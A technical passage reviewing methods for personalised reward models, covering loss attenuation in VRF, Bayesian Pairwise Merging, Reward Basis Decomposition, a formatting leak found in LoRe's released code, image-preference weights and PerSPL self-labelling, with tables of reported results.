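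A user's choice shows which kind of preference they have mainly when the bases disagree about the pair, and those are the only pairs that VRF's loss attenuates. The loss would therefore often give less weight to a user's answers to the kind of question that PReF selects. Discounting these answers may be sensible when learning the shared functions, since a choice credited to the wrong function damages the model for everyone, but it also slows learning from the comparisons that matter most for personalisation.

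The attenuation also doesn't depend directly on how many comparisons a user has made. As written, the loss averages over each user's comparisons and then over users, so each choice counts for more when the user has made fewer, as with LoRe. Attenuation could offset only a small part of a large difference in weight unless the verdicts were very far apart.

### The proof that gradients vanish

Lee and colleagues also offer a proof that the gradients on all the basis functions and user weights vanish as the reward-gap variance goes to infinity. If this held, extremely uncertain comparisons would have no effect on training.

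They begin with the derivatives of the loss with respect to the mean and the variance:

∂L/∂μ_Δ = −(1 − P)/√(1 + πσ_Δ²/8)

∂L/∂σ_Δ² = (π/16)·μ_Δ·(1 − P)/(1 + πσ_Δ²/8)^(3/2),

where P is the moderated probability of the user's choice. They argue that both go to zero as the variance grows. The gradient on a user weight multiplies the first by the verdict Δφ_k and the second by (Δφ_k − μ_Δ)², then adds the two products. The proof says that these multipliers are bounded, so the gradient must go to zero as well.

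The multipliers are not bounded in the case the proof needs. When the weights sum to 1, the variance can grow without limit only if the verdicts do, and the multipliers then grow too. The next table shows the example with both verdicts multiplied by 10 and by 100, and with weights of (0.5, 0.5). The last column shows how fast the loss falls as weight moves from the second basis to the first.

| Verdicts | Variance | Push on the mean | Pull on the weights |
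|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 20 and −10 | 225 | 0.039 | 1.18 |
| 200 and −100 | 22,500 | 0.0039 | 1.18 |

The gradient on the mean vanishes, as the proof shows, and so do the gradients on the basis scores when the verdicts grow in proportion, as they do here. But the gradient on the weights rises and then levels off at about 1.18. The encoder and the preference bases learn from the comparisons through these weights, so a comparison still affects training even when the variance is very large.

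The attenuated loss does prevent the pull from growing indefinitely. If the user had picked the other answer in the second row, the ordinary loss would pull on the weights with a strength of 29.8, and the attenuated loss with a strength of 2.0. This usefully limits the damage one surprising choice can do, but it is a weaker result than the one Lee and colleagues state.

### Loss attenuation in computer vision

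The idea of using a predicted variance to weaken training examples is older than reward modelling for chatbots. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained networks to estimate how far away each point in a photograph was. For each pixel, the network output both an estimate f and a variance s². If the noise is Gaussian, the loss they derived for a true depth y is

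(y − f)²/(2s²) + ½ log s².

A large variance shrinks the first term, so errors on that pixel matter less. The second term rises with the variance, which stops the network from reducing the loss by predicting a huge variance for every pixel. If the error is 2, for example, the loss is 2.0 with a variance of 1, 1.19 with a variance of 4, and 1.51 with a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, which is 4 here. In the depth experiments, Kendall and Gal used a version based on the absolute error because they found it usually worked better for such tasks.

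For classification, Kendall and Gal added Gaussian noise to the network's scores and averaged the resulting probabilities over random draws. With two classes, this amounts to averaging a sigmoid over a Gaussian, so Lee and colleagues' loss is closely related. The main difference is that Kendall and Gal's network outputs the variance, while VRF calculates it from the verdicts and weights. Unlike their network, VRF can't raise the variance alone, because changing the verdicts or weights generally changes the mean too.

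Kendall and Gal got moderate gains from attenuation. It raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 67.1% to 67.4% when the network labelled every pixel in photographs of street scenes. It reduced the relative error from 0.167 to 0.149 on Make3D, an outdoor depth dataset. The predicted variance was high for distant points, reflective surfaces and the edges of objects, where depth is hard to judge from a photograph.

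They intended this variance to represent noise in the data, and estimated model uncertainty separately by making repeated predictions with parts of the network randomly switched off. When they increased the training data from a quarter of Make3D to all of it, the average noise variance barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.49, while the variance from model uncertainty fell from 7.7 to 2.8. When they tested the network on indoor scenes instead, the noise variance did not rise, but the variance from model uncertainty rose to 4.9.

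The argument for attenuation is strongest when the uncertainty comes from noise, because a network gains little from fitting unpredictable errors. It is weaker when the uncertainty comes from ignorance about a user, because her choice may be entirely reliable and the only doubt may be which basis function explains it. Lee and colleagues' variance resembles Kendall and Gal's noise variance in that it remains large however much data a user with mixed tastes supplies, although its stated purpose is partly to deal with scarce data.

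### Neglect of hard examples

Attenuation can also keep a network from fitting examples that it could otherwise learn. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a simple wave with very little noise. The network fitted the wave well after about 100,000 updates with the ordinary squared error, but with the Gaussian version of Kendall and Gal's loss it still fitted part of the wave badly after 10 million.

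The gradient on the network's estimate is the error divided by the variance. Suppose that one region has an error of 0.1 and another an error of 1, and that the network has correctly set the variance to the squared error in each. The gradient is then 0.1/0.01 = 10 in the first region and 1/1 = 1 in the second. Training favours the region the network already fits well, which lowers the variance there further and increases the imbalance. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as the rich getting richer. In a dataset about the movement of objects, they found that the underweighted examples were the most important ones, because they recorded the physical interactions the network was supposed to learn.

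Their remedy multiplies the loss on each example by s^(2β), with β between 0 and 1. The program treats this factor as a constant when it calculates gradients, so the network can't lower the loss by changing it. With β = 0, the loss is unchanged. With β = 1, the estimate gets the same gradient as under ordinary squared error, though the network still learns a variance. With β = 0.5, the gradient is the error divided by the standard deviation instead of the variance, so it is 1 in both regions of the example. Seitzer and colleagues found that this value generally gave the best balance between accurate estimates and accurate variances. They caution that no single value suits every task, because someone has to decide whether the difficult examples are noise or the ones that matter.

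VRF should suffer less from this problem. An example with zero variance has the same gradient as under the ordinary loss, so easy examples don't get the enormous boost that a tiny variance gives them in regression. The attenuation also grows only with the square root of the variance. But a weaker form of the problem remains, because where the model mispredicts a user's choices, training can make the bases disagree more, which weakens the gradient on the average verdict. People with unusual tastes are most likely to suffer, since the model mispredicts their choices most often.

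*UDF-GMA* (2025), a method for assessing recorded movements, has another way to discourage a classifier from raising its variance as a "shortcut" for ignoring data. It adds a penalty of e^(s²) − 1, which is 1.7 for a variance of 1 and 54 for a variance of 4. The penalty makes sense when the variance is a separate output. In VRF, applying it to the reward-gap variance would push all the basis functions to give the same reward gap as each other on any given pair, which would produce a pooled reward model.

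A correction like Seitzer and colleagues' would fit VRF better. The program could multiply each comparison's loss by √(1 + πσ_Δ²/8), again treating the factor as a constant. The predicted probabilities would still be moderated, but the push on the mean would no longer shrink. In the example with weights of (0.5, 0.5), the push would be 0.41 instead of 0.30. Training VRF with and without this factor would show whether any improvement comes from discounting doubtful comparisons or from making the predictions less confident.

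## Full posteriors over user weights, and checks on what they recover, late 2026

VRF outputs a variance for each user, but little in its training makes that variance match how much remains unknown about her. Bayesian Pairwise Merging, introduced in *The Missing Coefficients* in September 2026, instead calculates a posterior over a user's weights directly from her choices, as choice modellers did long before language models. This is possible because its reward functions are fixed in advance, leaving only the weights and the noise in her choices to infer.

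Simulated users preferred the resulting models to an unpersonalised one, but they often liked models built from ordinary maximum-likelihood weights even better. Simulations of the posterior's accuracy gave little evidence that it had learned much from the choices. Other researchers checked whether personal weights contain any information about the person. They found none in two datasets of real people's choices between chatbot answers, but they found a clear benefit from personal weights in a dataset of choices between images.

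### From choices to a merged model

The method starts with L known reward functions, such as scores for readability or factual accuracy. For each one, the researchers trained a copy of the same language model to score highly on it. They call these copies experts. A personalised model is a weighted average of the experts' parameters,

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Lθ_L,

where the coefficients λ are non-negative and sum to 1. Merging requires no further training, so the system only needs a set of weights from each user.

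For each comparison, the program calculates how much the two answers differ on every reward, after putting the rewards on a common scale. It then divides these differences by the largest of them, ignoring signs. The resulting list d records which answer is better at what, but not how large the differences were. The chance that the user picks the first answer is

P = σ(w·d/τ),

where w is the user weights and τ is a temperature, which is low for a consistent user and high for an erratic one. Since w·d always lies between −1 and 1, fixing τ at 1 would keep every prediction between 27% and 73%.

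The prior on the weights is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Every reward has the same expected weight, 1/L. A small value of the parameter s means that most users care about only a few rewards, and a large value means that most users have nearly equal weights. The researchers set s for each task based on how the rewards were correlated, before seeing anyone's choices. The prior on τ has a median of 2. At that value, the favoured answer has only a 62% chance of being chosen even in the most one-sided comparison, so the method starts from the assumption that choices are noisy.

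The posterior has no simple formula, so the program draws 8,000 samples from it and uses the average weights as the merge coefficients. The table shows what happens if a user keeps picking the formal answer over the casual one in the earlier example, where d is (1, −1), assuming that s = 1 and τ stays at 2.

| Formal choices in a row | Maximum-likelihood weight on formality | Posterior mean | Posterior spread divided by prior spread |
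|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.27 |

The last column gives U, the researchers' measure of remaining uncertainty. U is the average standard deviation of the weights under the posterior, divided by the same average under the prior. U is 1 before any feedback, when the method returns the equal merge.

The untested directions described earlier remain a problem here. With 29 rewards, the weights can vary in 28 independent directions, and ten comparisons can test at most ten of them. The researchers prove that, given the tested part of the weights, the distribution over the rest is exactly what the prior implied. Uncertainty about the untested part can still change indirectly. For example, if a user's choices show that readability has a weight of 0.9, the other weights must sum to 0.1, even if no comparison tested them.

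### Win rates

The researchers tested the method on summaries of radiology reports (29 experts), photo captions (21 experts) and short stories (16 experts). Language models simulated the users, following descriptions such as an emergency doctor who wants the urgent finding first or a librarian choosing stories for young children. Each simulated user judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers kept only the choices that stayed the same in both.

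The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons that Bayesian Pairwise Merging won against each alternative.

| Alternative | Comparisons per user | Summaries | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 100 | 91.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| Equal merge | 500 | 88.4 | 78.7 | 76.1 |
| Maximum-likelihood merge | 100 | 28.4 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| Maximum-likelihood merge | 500 | 43.9 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
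| Merge that allows negative weights | 100 | 24.3 | 15.6 | 33.2 |
| Model trained separately for each user | 100 | 37.9 | 7.9 | 36.1 |

The wins over the equal merge are substantial, but the percentages leave out ties and cases where the verdict changed with the order of the answers. Counting each of these as half a win lowers the three figures with 100 comparisons to 76.5%, 71.9% and 58.6%. The same language model, given the same description, both supplied the feedback and judged the answers. Using GPT-5-mini as the judge instead gave similar results with 500 comparisons, with the personalised summaries winning 92.8% of the time and the captions 74.7%.

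Six pairs of simulated users with contrasting tastes provide better evidence that the weights were personal. In every pair, each user preferred the model fitted to her own choices over the one fitted to the other user's. A general improvement in quality could not produce this reversal. One of the researchers also chose captions as a picture-book editor and as a magazine editor, and in each role preferred the model fitted to that role's choices. That researcher knew the hypothesis, and the researchers do not present this demonstration as a test with independent users.

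### Stable weights and preferred outputs

The posterior means depended much less than the maximum-likelihood weights on which of a user's choices were used to fit them. The researchers fitted weights to three samples of each user's choices and added up the absolute differences between the results, which can total at most 2 for a pair of fits. With 25 comparisons, the posterior means differed by an average of 0.11 for summaries, 0.36 for captions and 0.09 for stories, while the maximum-likelihood weights differed by 1.00, 1.59 and 1.40. With 100 comparisons, the posterior means still varied only about a third to three-fifths as much as the maximum-likelihood weights.

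Stability alone has little value, since equal weights never vary and ignore the user. For stories, the variation in the posterior means rose from 0.09 with 25 comparisons to 0.39 with 100, then fell to 0.13 with 500. We would expect this if the estimates had barely moved from equal weights at first.

The researchers did not establish why the less stable maximum-likelihood weights produced better-liked models. One plausible reason is that the prior was too conservative for these users, because it was suited to noisy choices and the researchers had discarded every choice that changed with the order of the answers. The maximum-likelihood merges' lead also shrank with more comparisons, which reduced the prior's influence.

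A further experiment partly supports this explanation. The researchers moved the maximum-likelihood weights part of the way towards equal weights, using extra comparisons to choose how far. With 100 comparisons per user, they moved the weights a quarter of the way for captions and three-fifths for stories. The original weights had beaten the posterior means in both cases, but the adjusted weights lost to them, winning 41.9% of comparisons for captions and 44.5% for stories. For summaries, the researchers moved the weights a fifth of the way, and the adjusted weights still won 69.8% of comparisons with the posterior means.

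The method also assumes that the best coefficients for merging are the user's true reward weights, but averaging experts may dilute their skills, in which case more extreme coefficients could serve her better. On captions, the researchers used the inferred weights to score each expert, the equal merge and 20 random merges. The best candidate was always a single expert, and it outscored the personalised merge in 125 of 126 cases. But extreme coefficients are not always better. When the researchers selected a model for summaries in a similar way, its win rate against the equal merge was 53.5 points lower than the personalised merge's.

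Restricting the weights to non-negative values may also hurt performance. The merge that allowed negative weights, adapted from Spectral Souping, did better than Bayesian Pairwise Merging in nearly every comparison. It combined the experts with a different formula, but its advantage remained when both methods used that formula.

If the model and prior are right, the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate of the weights. Even then, it may not make the best merge.

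### Interval coverage

The posterior is also meant to show how uncertain the weights are. Coverage, the proportion of intervals that contain the true value, tests this. If the uncertainty is right, 90% intervals should have 90% coverage. In simulations, the method's 90% intervals for w/τ had 88.9% coverage with 10 comparisons and 89.2% with 25.

However, the researchers drew the simulated users from the method's own prior and generated their choices with its own formula. A correctly calculated posterior then has the right average coverage automatically, so the test mainly checks the calculation. Intervals based on the prior alone, without any choices, had coverage of 89.8% and 89.9% and were slightly narrower on average than the posterior intervals. The method may still have learned from the choices, since the intervals could have moved without shrinking, but good coverage here is not evidence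 that it did.

Doubling s in the fitted prior, so that it understated how much users differ, reduced coverage of the weights to between 70.6% and 77.1%. Reversing 5% or 15% of the choices had little effect on coverage. Across these tests, which used up to 100 comparisons per user, the posterior intervals for the weights were still 92% to 100% as wide as the prior intervals.

Average coverage can also be high when the intervals miss the weights that matter. In one simulation, a single reward had a weight of 0.8 and the others shared the rest. Coverage ranged from 93.6% to 96.6%, which is higher than required. Intervals that always missed the large weight and always contained the others would cover 15 of 16 weights for stories (93.8%) and 28 of 29 for summaries (96.6%). The close match suggests that the intervals almost always missed these users' one strong preference. The researchers warn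 that averaging can hide such misses.

### Personal weights compared with shared ones

Tests on real people's choices require a different approach, because nobody knows their true weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* separates what users share from what is particular to each of them by writing

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everybody and δ_u is the user's own deviation. Setting every δ_u to zero and measuring accuracy again shows how much the personal part contributes. A stricter test predicts a user's choices with another user's weights. If these do as well as her own, the personal part carries no useful information about her.

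The researchers used PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries compared chatbot answers. They sampled 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67% of held-out choices, 3 points more than the pooled reward model it started from. But setting every user's personal deviation δ_u to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the gain came from the shared weights. Neither removing the penalty on these deviations nor restricting the test to users with more than 200 or 250 comparisons helped. On both datasets, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than another user's weights did.

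Adapting to new users made predictions slightly worse, though the difference was within the noise. The table gives average results for 60 Community Alignment users whose choices the researchers had left out of the original training.

| Comparisons from the new user | Shared weights only (%) | With her own deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

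To check that the method could find personal preferences, the researchers created 60 artificial users with known and often opposing tastes. A user's own weights predicted her choices 40 points more accurately than another user's weights did. The researchers also planted a preference in PRISM's real data, making half the users like a certain feature of the answers and the other half dislike it. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So PRISM has enough data to reveal a strong division between users, but the test does not rule out weaker preferences or ones that this representation of the answers cannot express.

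The tests on artificial users also show why negative weights can matter. With a single basis reward function, LoRe, which requires non-negative weights, predicted 50.9% of choices, no better than chance. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 89.0%, because it could use the same function to represent users who liked something and users who disliked it. With two basis functions, LoRe was nearly as accurate as Reward Basis Decomposition.

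The same research casts doubt on LoRe's ten-point gain for new users in PRISM. The code released with LoRe formatted chosen answers as ordinary text but left brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones. A reward model could therefore recognise the chosen answer without learning anything about preferences. Correcting this lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to 59%, the same as the pooled model. LoRe's creators indicated in private correspondence that the fault had affected their reported results. Its exact effect on the published 71% is unclear, but that figure is no longer good evidence that four choices are enough to personalise a reward model. Any other study that used the released code without correcting it would have the same problem.

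### Weights for images

Results are more encouraging for people's choices between images. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) fitted personal weights over 50 visual dimensions for 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, a website where people compare computer-generated images. They tested each user's weights on 50 held-out comparisons. Personal weights were 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more accurate than shared ones, depending on how much data the users had supplied. For people with 31 to 60 training comparisons, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 77.1%.

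The same kind of comparison found no benefit for chatbot answers. Tastes in images may be stronger, or easier to describe with a weighted sum. The split into training and test data could also contribute, because Bai and colleagues held out individual comparisons, whereas the chatbot study held out whole turns of conversation. If a user compared several images for one prompt, her weights may partly reflect what she wanted for that prompt.

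Bai and colleagues also tried writing each user's weights as a shared part plus a penalised personal deviation, as in Reward Basis Decomposition. This added about a point for users with 21 to 60 training comparisons but nothing for those with the fewest, whom shrinkage should help most. But the method they compared it with also pulled each user's weights towards a shared estimate, so the result does not show how much shrinkage contributes.

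They also tested whether the fitted weights match a user's true ones. They created five artificial users with known weights on five image scores, including colourfulness and general appeal, and had them choose between images in 100 pairs. Each user always picked the image with the higher weighted score, so the choices had no noise. The fitted weights predicted about 90% of new choices, compared with about 80% for the best single score.

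The next table shows the cosine similarity between each user's true weights and the fitted ones, averaged over three datasets. The cosine is 1 if the two are proportional. The last column, calculated from the published weights, shows the similarity between the true weights and a guess that all weights are equal.

| Artificial user | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.87 | 1.00 |
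| Nearly equal weights | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Moderately varied weights | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Two dominant weights | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| One leading weight, others varied | 0.94 | 0.87 |

For three of the five users, equal weights would have been closer to the true weights than the fitted ones were. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that recovering exact weights is difficult even under these conditions. This is probably because several of the scores measure similar things, so giving too much weight to one and too little to another hardly changes which image wins. The fitted weights can therefore predict choices well without reliably describing what the user cares about. The errors could matter more once the system optimises new images for the reward, because it may find images on which the scores no longer agree.

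### Learning from unlabelled answers

In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to add training data without asking the user more questions, rather than measure the uncertainty caused by scarce data. Chatbots can produce any number of answers that nobody has judged, and PerSPL labels these as good or bad for each user using its current estimate of that user's preferences.

Ordinary reward scores are unsuitable for this because they have no fixed zero point. A model might score one pair 101 and 100 and another pair 1 and 0. It would rank both pairs correctly, but no single threshold could separate the good answers from the bad. PerSPL therefore adds a small penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, so that both pairs would score about 0.5 and −0.5.

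The program then fits a curve for each user that converts a score into the probability that she would have chosen an answer with that score. It labels an unjudged answer only if this probability is clearly high or low, and trains the reward model on these labels together with her real choices. It repeats this several times, each time with a newly initialised reward model.

Xu and colleagues compared PerSPL with seven other methods on four datasets. The table gives accuracy for new users, including for MRM, which learns a starting point that it can quickly adapt to each person.

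| Accuracy for new users (%) | Pooled model | LoRe | MRM | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 89.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 95.5 |
| HelpSteer2 (simulated users) | 63.2 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 examples per training user | 64.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| Chatbot Arena, 12 comparisons per new user | 78.1 | 78.4 | 77.2 | 81.0 |

PerSPL had the highest average accuracy in every setting, though its lead over the next best method was sometimes only 0.3 points. The gain on Chatbot Arena is the most interesting because its users are real and the other personalised methods barely improved on the pooled model. PerSPL uses the same reward formula as LoRe, so the 2.6-point difference between them comes from training. But the extra labels also train the basis reward functions that all users share. The Community Alignment results showed that better shared functions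 can raise accuracy even if the personal weights contribute nothing, so these accuracies alone do not show how much of the gain comes from the personal weights.

The unjudged answers add no new evidence about the user, since the model labels them using its existing estimate of her. If that estimate is wrong, training on the labels could reinforce the mistake. The confidence threshold gives limited protection when data is scarce. Suppose a new user has made 12 comparisons and the model scores every chosen answer above every rejected one. The fitted curve then jumps from 0 to 1, and the program treats almost every unjudged answer as a confident case. A posterior over her weights could show that 12 choices leave many other estimates plausible, but Xu and colleagues fit a single set of weights for each user.
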